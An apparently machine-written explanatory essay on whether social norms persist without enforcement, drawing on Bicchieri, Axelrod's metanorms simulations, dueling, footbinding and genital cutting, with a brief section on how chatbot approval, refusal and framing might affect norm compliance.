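# Do norms last without punishment, and can AI approval or refusal replace it?

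## What norms are and what holds them in place

A social norm is an informal rule about how the members of a group should behave. One example is the norm that people should return lost wallets to their owners. Returning a wallet takes effort and means giving up any cash inside, and people who don't return one usually go unpunished. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal et al., 2019) measured how often people follow this norm when nobody checks. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries. They told the employee at the desk that they had found the wallet in the street, then left without giving contact details. Each wallet was a transparent case with a key, a grocery list and business cards showing the owner's email address. Employees emailed the owners of 40% of the wallets with no money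 and 51% of those with $13.45. In the three countries where some wallets held $94.15, employees emailed the owners of 72% of those.

People were thus more likely to follow the norm when breaking it would have paid more. Fear of getting caught explains little of this, since bystanders, security cameras and differences in lost-property law barely affected the pattern. Cohn and colleagues attributed this to concern for the owner and a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. People returned wallets containing a key, which is useless to anyone but the owner, about 9 percentage points more often than wallets without one. Survey respondents also rated keeping a wallet as more like stealing the more cash it held. Compliance still varied widely between countries, with reporting rates ranging from 14% to 76%.

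### Conventions, sanctions and internalization

Game theorists describe an established norm as an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior that no single person gains by leaving, given what everyone else does. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, lists several forces that can keep such a pattern going, often at the same time: a desire to coordinate, fear of sanctions, a wish to signal group membership, and imitation.

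A norm is a convention when people follow it to coordinate with each other. Conventions enforce themselves, because anyone who departs from one alone loses the benefit of coordinating. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives the example of traders on a stock exchange floor who signal with their fingers how many shares they want. A trader who invents new signals breaks no moral rule and need not feel guilty, but loses the trade because nobody understands the order.

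Other norms require people to give something up. Colleagues who share an office kitchen all prefer it clean, but each would rather leave the washing-up to someone else. A norm is sanction-dependent if people would break it when nobody reacted. A sanction is any reaction to someone's conduct that makes them better or worse off. It may be material, such as a fine or a bonus, or social, such as a cold look or a word of thanks.

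Sanctioning people who break a norm is often unpleasant or risky. A colleague can wash every cup and still leave the scolding to others, which is second-order free riding, or following a norm while leaving other people to enforce it. One remedy is a metanorm, a norm about how to react to norm breaking, such as the duty to punish that the political scientist Robert Axelrod modeled in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) objects that this creates the same problem again, because somebody must then enforce the metanorm. Metanorms can also favor leaving offenders alone. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026), participants in Quebec preferred doing nothing to punishing, although they punished more after watching other people do so.

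A person who has internalized a norm follows it for its own sake and feels guilty about breaking it even when no one sees, so no enforcer is needed. Much early sociology explained social order by this process, called internalization. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the beliefs about honesty that people acquire in childhood often fail to predict whether they behave honestly.

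### Bicchieri's account of social norms

In Bicchieri's theory, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it, but only if they believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (normative expectations). Some people also need to believe that the others may reward or punish them. The population can be a handful of people or a whole nation. Each person's reference network consists of the people whose conduct and expectations matter to them when they decide whether to follow the norm.

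Unlike a habit or a firm moral conviction, the preference for following a social norm depends on what other people do. People in Pittsburgh would keep wearing coats in winter even if their neighbors stopped, but they might well stop telling the truth in a town where everybody lied.

Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what such preferences do. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player one unit more whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium for players who care only about the money. Players who follow a norm of cooperation, and expect it of each other, instead like mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and finally cooperating alone. Each now wants to match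 the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A player who sees the other defect may go back to playing the original game.

Expectations about other people can sustain a norm that few people privately support. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a norm but think that most others support it.

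Bicchieri distinguishes three reasons for meeting such expectations: fear of punishment, a desire to please, and acceptance that the expectations are reasonable. The first two weaken when nobody can see who did what, and Bicchieri argues that a norm can then survive only if a critical number of people accept it as legitimate. On this account, people feel guilty only about violating expectations they regard as fair, so a person whom everyone has lied to will not feel guilty about lying back. An internal motive therefore depends more on other people's conduct than the word "internalized" suggests.

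### A condition for compliance

A single inequality can hold these motives together. A person follows a norm when

c ≤ k + g + p·s

Here c is what the person would gain by breaking the norm, k is the benefit of coordination they would lose, and g is the guilt they would feel. In the last term, the expected sanction, p is the chance that somebody notices and reacts, and s is how much the reaction would hurt the person. The inequality is a simplification devised here to compare different norms on the same terms, not an established law of behavior.

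It does have precedents. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, review a family of models that put norms into a person's utility function, the score that the person tries to maximize. In an early one by the economist George Akerlof, a person who breaks a norm collects the material gain, then loses something for acting against a personal belief and something more in reputation. Written out, with x = 1 for following the norm and x = 0 for breaking it, the utility is

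u(x) = A₀π(x) − A₁(1 − x)y − A₂(1 − x)ȳ

where π is the material payoff, y is 1 if the person believes in the norm and 0 otherwise, ȳ is the share of people who support it, and the A's are weights. Following the norm is at least as good as breaking it when A₀[π(0) − π(1)] ≤ A₁y + A₂ȳ. The left side corresponds to c, and the terms on the right to g and to the expected sanction. Any loss of coordination would sit inside the material payoff.

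The first example is the trader, with invented numbers. Private gestures would save $2 worth of attention on each trade, so c = 2. A misunderstood order would lose the trader a $50 profit, so k = 50. With no guilt and no sanction, the condition is 2 ≤ 50, so the trader keeps to the convention even though nobody would object to a breach.

Skipping the washing-up in the office kitchen saves effort worth $10 and loses no benefit from coordination, so c = 10 and k = 0. Suppose a person would pay $3 to avoid the guilt and $20 to avoid colleagues' reaction, and that colleagues notice and react half the time. The right side is then 3 + 0.5 × 20 = 13, so the person washes up. If colleagues stop reacting, it drops to 3 and the person stops washing up. The norm holds only if colleagues react at least 35% of the time, since 3 + 0.35 × 20 = 10. Someone who would pay $12 to avoid the guilt would wash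 up even if nobody else were there to notice.

An online experiment in *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) gives an idea of how large g is in practice. Participants moved a circle across a screen while their money shrank every second, and the instructions told them that the rule was to wait at a red light. Waiting cost them about half of their possible earnings. They played alone and anonymously, and jumping the light harmed nobody, so k and p·s were both zero. Between 55% and 70% waited. Part of the motive is respect for the rule itself, and part is a wish to do what others do or approve of. In a companion task, only about a fifth of participants would wait regardless of what other people did or thought. The g in the inequality covers both parts. Lahno, in *Norms as Equilibria*, doubts that a pure theory of rational choice can explain why norms motivate people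 at all. The inequality includes the size of the motive but doesn't explain where it comes from.

The same researchers then added sanctions to a version in which jumping the light also canceled a donation to charity. A 10% chance of losing all their earnings barely changed people's compliance, which went from 61% to 62%, while a 90% chance raised it to 78%. The expected loss from a 10% risk is much smaller than the half of their earnings that people lost by waiting, so the inequality predicts that most would ignore it. It also predicts that people whose guilt fell just short of the gain from jumping the light would start to comply, but hardly any did. Weak sanctions may therefore deter less than adding the expected penalty to guilt would suggest. The rule was also arbitrary and had just been announced by an experimenter, so the figures are a poor guide to how strongly people feel about norms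 they grew up with.

### Persistence and recovery

A norm persists if people go on following it while nothing disturbs it. It recovers if they return to it after some of them have stopped. Decay, a gradual fall in compliance, is a failure to persist. But a norm can seem solid for many years because nothing has tested it.

Both examples persist when everyone complies, but they can withstand different amounts of noncompliance. Suppose a share x of traders still use the standard signals and the rest use a rival set. A trader who sticks with the standard reaches x of the others, and one who switches reaches 1 − x. The coordination benefit of staying is then k = 50x − 50(1 − x), or 100x − 50. As long as x is above 52%, this exceeds the $2 saving, and traders who left have a reason to come back. In the kitchen, suppose only people who wash up themselves react to those who do not, so that p falls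 to 0.5x, where x is now the share who still wash up. The condition becomes 10 ≤ 3 + 10x, and the norm fails once more than 30% of colleagues have stopped. If guilt shrinks in the same proportion, as Bicchieri's argument suggests it might, the norm fails once about 23% have stopped.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the same structure. A community with strict norms of honesty can shun one thief who moves in. If a large band of thieves arrives instead, residents stop expecting honesty from others and lose their reason to be honest themselves, so the norm disappears.

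Real conventions can be more fragile than people's incentives would suggest. Baronchelli (2024) observes in *Shaping new norms for AI* that an established norm is hard to overturn because complying is in everyone's interest. Yet experiments in which people had to settle on shared names for things suggested that a committed minority of about 25% could change the whole group's convention. A likely reason is that committed people never switch back, whatever the consequences for them, while everyone else adjusts.

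In the traffic-light experiment, Gächter and colleagues let some participants watch up to six earlier players before deciding whether to wait. Among groups of two or more, seeing one player break the rule cut compliance by about eight percentage points from a baseline of 77%. When all six broke the rule, 55% of participants still waited. Participants later played once more alone, and those who had seen more violations still broke the rule somewhat more often, but at least 58% of each group complied.

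### Where AI systems enter

A person who finds a wallet can now ask a chatbot what to do with the cash. The chatbot can approve of keeping it, through praise, agreement or validation, or criticize the idea. It can refuse to help with a request, such as drafting a false message to the owner. It can also frame keeping the cash as normal or deviant, for instance by saying that most people hand wallets in.

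These responses affect different parts of the inequality. Criticism might add to guilt, or act as a social sanction if the user cares whether the chatbot approves of the plan. A refusal reduces the gain from breaking the norm if the user can't easily get the help elsewhere. Framing affects the user's expectations, and therefore how much coordination or disapproval they believe is at stake. None of these responses counts as a sanction unless it leaves the user better or worse off, and a chatbot isn't part of anyone's reference network by default.

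The distinction matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions and values of the people they serve. Developers train these systems on human judgments, which the systems can then influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this feedback loop. Suppose users of an assistant condemn pocketing the cash, and its developers train the next version to respect this view. If users hold the view because they find it reasonable, it should outlast a change in the assistant. If they hold it mainly because the assistant keeps criticizing that behavior, the developers are partly measuring the effect of their own product, and the view may fade once a new version reacts differently. An assistant may also sustain a norm that people would otherwise have dropped for good reasons. To tell these cases apart, developers have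 to know how many people would comply without the assistant's reactions, and whether compliance would return after an assistant had weakened it.

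## The view that norms decay when nobody enforces them

If a norm costs people something to follow and nobody reacts when they break it, those who break it do better than those who comply. Others may notice and do the same. The best-known formal version of this argument is a computer simulation in Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Axelrod counts a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. Punishment is part of this definition, so a norm that nobody enforces already counts as partly gone. Whether people would keep following it is a separate question, and the simulation tracks compliance and punishment separately.

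### Axelrod's norms game

Twenty players each get four chances per generation to defect, for example by cheating on an exam. For each chance, players know the probability S that any given player will see the defection, which is drawn at random between 0 and 1. A player's strategy has two parts, boldness (B) and vengefulness (V). The player defects whenever S is below B, and punishes a defection they see with probability V. B and V each take one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

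In Axelrod's game, a defector gains 3 points and each of the other 19 players loses 1. Anyone who punishes the defector loses 2 points and takes 9 from the defector. Axelrod follows a player called Lee, with boldness of 2/7 and vengefulness of 4/7, through one generation. Lee defected once and gained 3 points, but another player saw it and punished Lee, who lost 9. The others defected 36 times, so Lee lost another 36 points. Lee saw about half of those defections and punished nine of them, losing 18 more points and finishing with −60.

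Scores then determine which strategies survive. A player with an average score leaves one copy of its strategy in the next generation, a player one standard deviation above the average leaves two, and a player one standard deviation below leaves none. Small random mutations introduce new strategies. Players don't look ahead or work out the best move. The process can stand for biological reproduction or for trial and error, but Axelrod prefers to read it as people imitating those who seem to be doing better.

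Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations. One run ended with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, which is a partly established norm. Two ended with little of either. In the other two, the norm had collapsed, with high boldness and almost no vengefulness. When Axelrod pooled the changes from one generation to the next, he found that the three outcomes were stages of one process. Boldness falls first, then vengefulness declines, and finally boldness rises again and stays high.

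The payoffs explain this sequence. Suppose that all players are equally vengeful. A defector gains 3 points and expects to lose 171SV points to the 19 potential punishers. Each of the others loses 1 point and expects to spend 2SV on punishing. The defector therefore finishes ahead of the others by

4 − 169SV

Vengefulness starts at about one-half on average, so defecting is worthwhile only if S is below about 5%. Bold players do badly and die out. But players who punish also fall behind. They lose 2 points each time they punish, while the 9 points they take from one defector lower the average score of their 19 rivals by less than half a point. The best strategy at this stage is neither to defect nor to punish. This is second-order free riding, since punishers provide a public good that others can exploit (Henrich and Boyd 2001). As vengefulness declines, defecting becomes safer. Once vengefulness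 falls below 4/169, or about 2%, defecting is worthwhile even when everybody is certain to see it.

After vengefulness declines and before boldness returns, nearly everyone complies with the norm, though hardly anyone would punish a breach. Two of Axelrod's five runs ended at this stage. Someone who measured only compliance would have thought the norm was secure.

### Punishing people who do not punish

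Axelrod's remedy is the metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish violations. In one of his examples, from Texas in 1930, a white mob burned down a courthouse to kill a Black prisoner inside. When a bystander remarked that the fire was a shame, someone hit him in the mouth with a bottle and broke several of his teeth.

In the metanorms game, a player who sees a defection and ignores it can also be punished. Each of the 18 remaining players notices the omission with the same probability S and punishes it with the same probability V, again giving up 2 points to take away 9. A player who ignores a defection now loses an expected 162SV points, compared with 2 points for punishing it. When V is one-half, punishing loses the player fewer points if S is above about 2.5%. In all five of Axelrod's runs, vengefulness rose, boldness fell and the norm became established.

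This result holds only if the population starts with enough vengefulness; otherwise the norm collapses as before. Players must also be as willing to punish non-punishers as they are to punish defectors. If these two tendencies could change separately, players could do better by no longer punishing non-punishers, and then nobody would have a reason to punish defectors either. Axelrod guessed that people who are angry about an offense also tend to be angry with those who tolerate it, but he called the role of metanorms speculative.

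### What happens in longer runs

Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations are a small sample. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reprogrammed both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. In the original norms game, the norm almost always collapsed. In the metanorms game, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed too.

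The norm collapses because it deters nearly all defection. Galan and Izquierdo showed that the metanorms game has two stable states. One is complete collapse, and in the other everyone is fully vengeful and boldness is 4/169 (about 2.4%), the value of S at which the defector's advantage above falls to zero when V is 1. Players in that second state defect only when hardly anyone is likely to see them, so a player who ignores a defection is also unlikely to get caught. Among the defections that somebody sees, S averages about 1.6%. A player who ignores one therefore loses about 162 × 0.016, or 2.6 points, only slightly more than the 2 points lost by punishing it. If boldness falls to 1.8%, ignoring a defection loses fewer points than punishing it. Forgiving players then become more common, which weakens the threat against other forgiving players, and eventually bold players return.

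Vengefulness can also decline by chance. In many generations nobody defects, so vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score and its level drifts at random. By the time somebody defects, too few players may be willing to punish it.

Two of Galan and Izquierdo's variations support this explanation. When they raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs. Boldness settled at 11/169, and at that level a player who ignores a defection loses about 7 points. A norm that people often break can be easier to keep up than one they rarely break, because those who fail to punish get caught more often. In the other variation, when a player punished a non-punisher, both lost only a tenth as many points. The norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. With these payoffs, a player who ignores a defection in the state described above loses only about a quarter of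 a point. Galan and Izquierdo consider this variation more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who arrives late but seldom at colleagues who fail to grumble.

Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) found in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* that how often the norm collapses also depends on programming choices that have little social meaning. When nobody defects, every player scores zero, and Axelrod's rule, taken literally, then has every player leave two copies. Galan and Izquierdo's program followed this rule and removed the surplus players at random, which made vengefulness fluctuate widely. When Mahmoud and colleagues let each player leave only one copy in such cases, far fewer runs collapsed. The mutation rate also had a large effect, and the norm was most fragile at intermediate rates.

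| Version of the metanorms game | Length of runs | Runs in which the norm collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | 100 generations | 0 of 5 |
| Galan and Izquierdo | 1,000,000 generations | nearly 70% of 1,000 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, one copy each when all scores are equal | 1,000,000 generations | 13% of 1,000 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | 1,000,000 generations | 40% of 1,000 |
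| Mahmoud and colleagues, mutation rate cut to 0.01% | 1,000,000 generations | 0 of 1,000 |

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for ways to prevent the collapse. They replaced reproduction with imitation, so that players with poor scores copied better ones. When everyone copied the single best player, the norm still collapsed in long runs, because the top scorer has often just got away with behavior that fails once everyone adopts it. When players instead copied a randomly chosen player with an above-average score, the norm held in every run of a million rounds.

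Axelrod's players can also, unrealistically, punish someone for ignoring a defection that they did not witness. Without this ability, the threat against non-punishers is weaker, and the norm again tended to collapse. Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues solved this problem in *Overcoming Omniscience in Axelrod's Model* with a different learning rule. Each player keeps separate tallies of what it has gained or lost by defecting, by punishing and by failing to punish. Players who score below average then adjust their boldness and vengefulness by one step, based on which choices have served them badly. The norm held in all 1,000 runs, each lasting a million rounds.

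These remedies change how players learn, but they all keep the threat against people who fail to punish, so none of them shows a costly norm lasting without enforcement. A group can also pay someone to punish offenders. Mahmoud and colleagues compare this to frontier towns that hired a gunfighter to keep the peace, and note that a small levy is enough while offenders are few.

Some models weaken the claim that enforcement must die out. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, showed that punishment can survive even in large groups when it leaves the punisher worse off. Part of the reason is that punishers lose little when there are few offenders, so they do only slightly worse than cooperators who never punish, and competition between groups can make up the difference. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*,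 argue that competition between groups is unnecessary. Punishing can benefit the individual who does it in their simulations, where punishers may let some offenses pass, offenders can respond to punishment by cooperating later, and people belong to several groups at once. These models don't show what happens to a norm after enforcement has stopped.

### Harmful norms last as well as useful ones

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a more general result in 1992, which Sripada explains in detail in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*. A large group repeatedly plays a two-phase game. In the first phase, each player cooperates or defects. In the second, each player can harm any other player, at some loss to themselves. Boyd and Richerson considered a strategy of cooperating, punishing defectors, and also punishing those who fail to punish. Once everyone follows this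 strategy, a few players who try something else do worse, so their strategies cannot spread, however large the group is.

Nothing in the argument requires the enforced behavior to be cooperative. Suppose that following a rule costs a person c and changes the payoff of each of the other n − 1 members by b, which can be positive or negative. If everyone else follows the rule and punishes breaches, the payoffs are

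following the rule: (n − 1)b − c

breaking the rule: (n − 1)b − p·s

where p·s is the expected sanction, as in the compliance condition. The term (n − 1)b is the same in both lines, because it depends on what the others do. A person therefore follows the rule if c < p·s, whatever the value of b. Punishing has to pay as well. If it costs e to punish someone, and a person who fails to do so can expect a sanction of p′·s′, the second condition is e < p′·s′. The benefit of the rule to the group does not appear in either condition.

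Suppose each member of a group of ten loses 10 points by complying with a rule and an expected 12 points in sanctions by breaking it. If each person's compliance gives every other member 5 points, someone who complies when everyone else does ends up with 45 − 10 = 35 points, and a lone offender ends up with 33. If each person's compliance instead takes 5 points from every other member, the complier ends up with −55 and the lone offender with −57. Complying is 2 points better in both cases, although everyone in the second group would be better off without the rule. That group stays stuck with the rule because nobody can gain by being the only one to break it.

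Sripada uses this result to explain why societies can uphold rules on food, sex and ritual that solve no problem of cooperation. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, say that repeated rewards and punishments can stabilize almost any behavior, from helping to ruthless spite. However, the result concerns norms that are already common. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, stress that it does not explain how such norms get started, since the first few people to cooperate or punish make sacrifices and get little in return. A useful norm may well be more likely to spread than a harmful one, but once it is established, its usefulness does not protect it if people stop enforcing it.

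Groups can also encourage punishment by rewarding it. Kendal, Feldman and Aoki (2006) used models of cultural change to compare rewarding people who punish with punishing people who don't. In the notation above, a reward makes punishing worthwhile if the reward's expected value is greater than e, so the group's benefit from the rule is again irrelevant. If everyone does their duty, nobody has to carry out the threat against non-punishers, but a group that relies on rewards has to give one every time somebody punishes.

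Rewards can also directly support wasteful behavior. In laboratory experiments reported in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020), people who could reward each other contributed more to a project that was inefficient for the group.

### Dueling as an honor code

An honor code can make people act against their own interests and do what they privately think is wrong. In 1804, Aaron Burr challenged Alexander Hamilton to a duel and killed him. In Axelrod's account, Hamilton wrote the night before the duel that his principles forbade him to shed blood in an illegal private fight. He had a wife and children, owed money and bore Burr no ill will, and he stood to lose much and gain little. He was also reluctant to set a bad example. He still accepted the challenge because he believed he could be useful in future public crises only if he conformed to what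 he called "public prejudice".

If Hamilton had declined, the general public would therefore have sanctioned him by no longer listening to him. In the compliance condition, c was very large, since it included the risk of death and the harm to his family. The coordination benefit was negligible, and the guilt term was negative because dueling went against his conscience. A public figure could hardly decline a challenge in secret, so p was close to 1. The expected loss of influence, s, had to outweigh everything else.

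People also gave up little by imposing the sanction. In Axelrod's games, a punisher gives up 2 points each time, but a citizen who loses confidence in a politician gives up almost nothing. Axelrod describes the same mechanism in a society where few people keep promises. Everyone avoids dealing with promise-breakers out of self-interest, which punishes them without anyone else giving anything up. Second-order free riding is not a problem if people want to impose the sanction anyway. An honor code of this kind could last for centuries if people looked down on men who declined duels, even if nobody punished those who didn't.

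If the public stops holding a refusal against a man, the right side of Hamilton's inequality becomes negative and he has no reason to fight. The theory therefore predicts that dueling will end quickly once the sanction is gone, at least among men who object to it as Hamilton did. Dueling has all but disappeared, but Axelrod does not trace how this happened. The public may have stopped despising men who refused, and more men then refused. Or so many men may have refused that a refusal no longer revealed anything about a man's character, in which case the sanction disappeared because the norm was already failing. Hamilton's letter is good evidence that sanctions can uphold a norm that people reject, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the sanctions stop.

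### An experiment with a wasteful norm

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would enforce a norm that makes their group poorer. They adapted the public goods game, in which players divide money between themselves and a shared account. Contributions normally make the group richer, but in this version they never did. The players were 232 students in Melbourne, who played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In half of the groups, each unit contributed paid 0.2 units to every member, so the contributor lost 0.8 units and the group lost 0.2. In the other half, each unit paid 0.25 to every member, so the group broke even.

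Players received 30 units per round and could contribute up to 20. In some groups they could then see what the others had contributed and pay 1 unit to take 3 units away from another player. Players' labels changed after every round and they did not learn who had punished them, so they could hardly take revenge.

| Effect of contributions on the group | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
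|---|---|---|
| Loses money | 0.7 units | 3.4 units |
| Breaks even | 1.6 units | 5.6 units |

Without punishment, contributions started high and then declined, as they usually do in public goods experiments, but they settled at a higher level when players could punish each other. Nearly three-quarters of the players who could punish did so at least once. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it. In the groups where contributing wasted money, being able to punish left players with 10.8 fewer units on average by the end, not counting what they spent on punishing.

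Abbink and colleagues wanted to know whether the punishment reflected a norm or was only a way for players to extort money from each other. They asked 115 other people to rate how appropriate each possible contribution was in the version that wasted money. Raters could earn a bonus by choosing the rating that most others chose, which gave them a reason to report the shared view instead of their own. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Abbink and colleagues suggest that people were applying familiar ideas of fairness or generosity without considering the consequences.

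Punishment may have strengthened these judgments as well as people's incentives to contribute. Some raters first saw a record of 19 rounds played by an actual group. Those who saw a game without punishment were less critical of contributing nothing than raters who had seen only the instructions. Among the 30 raters who saw games with punishment, those who saw more of it tended to be more critical of contributing nothing, with a rank correlation of about 0.67. The sample is small, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But the pattern suggests that when sanctions stop, people may also begin to doubt that others still care about the norm. The original models leave this out because their players have no beliefs about what others approve of.

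The experiment partly supports Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can uphold harmful behavior. Players contributed 3.4 of a possible 20 units on average, so the wasteful norm was far from universal. They also could not discuss the rule or leave the group, while people outside the laboratory can often do both.

### What the models predict for a value nobody enforces

For a value that nobody enforces and that brings no coordination benefit, the compliance condition reduces to c ≤ g. Axelrod's players feel no guilt, so we should expect almost all of them to stop complying, however much the value benefits the group.

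This prediction needs several assumptions, and the easiest to question is that people feel no guilt when they break a norm. In the traffic-light experiment by Gächter and colleagues, more than half of participants waited although nobody could punish them. Axelrod accepts that a norm is stable if everyone has internalized it so strongly that breaking it feels worse than complying, but he thinks this is rare. If only most people have internalized it, the rest can break it and prosper. Axelrod therefore argues that internalization may also have to make people enjoy punishing offenders. That conclusion depends on the compliant majority eventually imitating the offenders, which people have no reason to do if their guilt doesn't depend on how others behave.

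The models also assume that people copy whoever is doing best. To do that, people must see that offenders are better off, which is hard if offenses are secret or the gains are small. If people instead copy what most others do, a common norm is partly protected even when people gain by breaking it.

Enforcement itself dies out only if punishing leaves the punisher worse off overall. Hamilton's case shows that some sanctions are almost no burden to the punisher. Such sanctions may still support a value that has no formal penalties, so anyone testing the prediction has to make sure that gossip, avoidance and loss of trust have stopped too.

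The models predict which way compliance will move after enforcement stops, but not whether the change will take a year or a century. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs of the original norms game, boldness began to surge after about 60 generations. With metanorms, the decline took around 300,000 generations at Axelrod's mutation rate and about 25,000 at a tenth of that rate. Galan and Izquierdo point out that there is no clear way to translate such steps into real time.

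## The view that some norms last without punishment

Real people often benefit from acting alike, feel guilty when they break a norm, and copy the majority. Axelrod's model leaves out all three, and its players copy whoever scores best instead. Each of the three can keep a norm going without visible punishment, but only under certain conditions.

### Coordination

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gives an example from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. If both people called back, the line was busy, and if both waited, the call did not resume. Residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller would call back. New residents learned the rule from others or from experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the cutoffs ended.

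The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives payoffs for a similar case, where each person would rather the other paid for the second call. The first number in each cell is the original caller's payoff.

| | Other person calls back | Other person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Original caller calls back | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Original caller waits | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Under the Oberlin rule, the original caller gets 1 and the other person gets 2. A caller who waits, hoping the other person will pay, gets 0. In the compliance condition, waiting saves the price of a call (c = 1) but loses a conversation worth 2 (k = 2). Breaking the rule therefore leaves the caller worse off even without punishment.

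Lewis defines a convention, roughly, as a regularity that everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. There must also be another regularity that could have served the same purpose. *Convention for One* (2026) calls this arguably still the standard account in philosophy.

A convention doesn't necessarily depend on punishment, even if people also punish those who break it. American police stop drivers who use the left side of the road, but Lewis points out that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would do so too, whatever the police did. He thinks people will usually reproach or distrust someone who breaks a convention, since that person acts against everyone's preferences, including their own.

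Conventions also pass easily to newcomers. Lewis imagines four campers who agree that each will look for firewood in a different direction. Years later, one has left and a newcomer who never heard of the agreement has taken the vacant direction. The newcomer keeps searching there because the other three have already searched everywhere else.

A convention lasts only while people benefit from matching each other and expect enough others to conform. It doesn't have to be the best one available. Lewis discusses hunters who could eat well by catching a stag together but each catch rabbits instead. A stag hunt fails if even one hunter leaves, so no hunter gains by going after the stag alone.

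### Footbinding as a marriage convention

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) argues that a Chinese family that disliked footbinding could not safely abandon it alone, because other families would still want brides with bound feet for their sons. Parents explained that a daughter needed bound feet to marry properly. They began binding when girls were about six to eight, although the practice was extremely painful, crippled the girls and may have killed one in ten. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 with severe penalties and failed completely.

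In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise provided husbands for the daughters of families who kept the first. Later societies used the same pledge, and one founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Reformers also explained the harm footbinding did and pointed out that people elsewhere did not practice it.

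According to Mackie, a pledge works once enough families have joined for their children to marry each other. Each new family then widens the choice of partners. Beyond a tipping point, families outside the group do better by joining it, so the custom should end quickly. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

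Other researchers doubt that marriage explains footbinding. The anthropologist Hill Gates found that the custom was more common where girls could do useful work sitting down, such as making textiles at home. Gates argues that it declined as factory goods replaced homemade ones. Hardly any of the women Gates surveyed remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. Mackie replies that reformers may have influenced these women indirectly, and that families openly weighed marriage prospects against the need for labor.

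*Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) covers 7,314 rural women, two-thirds of whom did not marry into a higher social position. The Harvard Gazette's *Unraveling a brutal custom* (2011) reports that researchers found no overall link between bound feet and marrying into a more prosperous household, although the women they surveyed had expected one. These findings count against the idea that footbinding helped women marry up, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that it was a convention, since a custom that nearly everyone follows gives nobody an advantage. Testing that idea would require knowing how a family would have fared if it had stopped alone. Parents could also have been wrong about this for generations, because finding out meant risking a daughter's marriage.

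The rapid end of footbinding fits Mackie's account, but Gates's survey casts doubt on whether pledges had much effect in the countryside. A change in demand for women's work may have started footbinding's decline there.

### Genital cutting in Sudan

Mackie expected that public pledges would end female genital cutting too. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of Somali university students in which 60% of women and 58% of men wanted to abolish the practice, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have their own daughters cut. Villages in Senegal, starting with Malicounda, later devised their own pledge, which Mackie reports clearly succeeded there. Development agencies have since spent millions of dollars a year on programs based on the idea that families cut their daughters to coordinate with other families.

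Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*. In their basic model, two families can arrange a marriage only if both cut or neither does. Suppose a marriage adds 10 to a family's payoff, cutting a daughter subtracts 4, and a share x of families cut. A family that cuts can expect 10x − 4, and one that does not can expect 10(1 − x). The two are equal when x is 70%. Above that level, more families start cutting until all do, and below it, cutting dies out. If the model is right, nearly all communities should have cutting rates close to 0% or 100%.

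In 2013, the researchers visited a school in each of 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer truthfully when asked about cutting, so the researchers looked for a physical sign. Families there almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of girls starting school, and doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local term for cutting. The researchers used the pictures and answers to calculate a cutting rate for each community, based on about 2,300 girls.

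The rate was 100% in one community and intermediate in the other 44, with no gap dividing them into a high group and a low group. A statistical model in which every community was different fit the data far better than one with two types of community.

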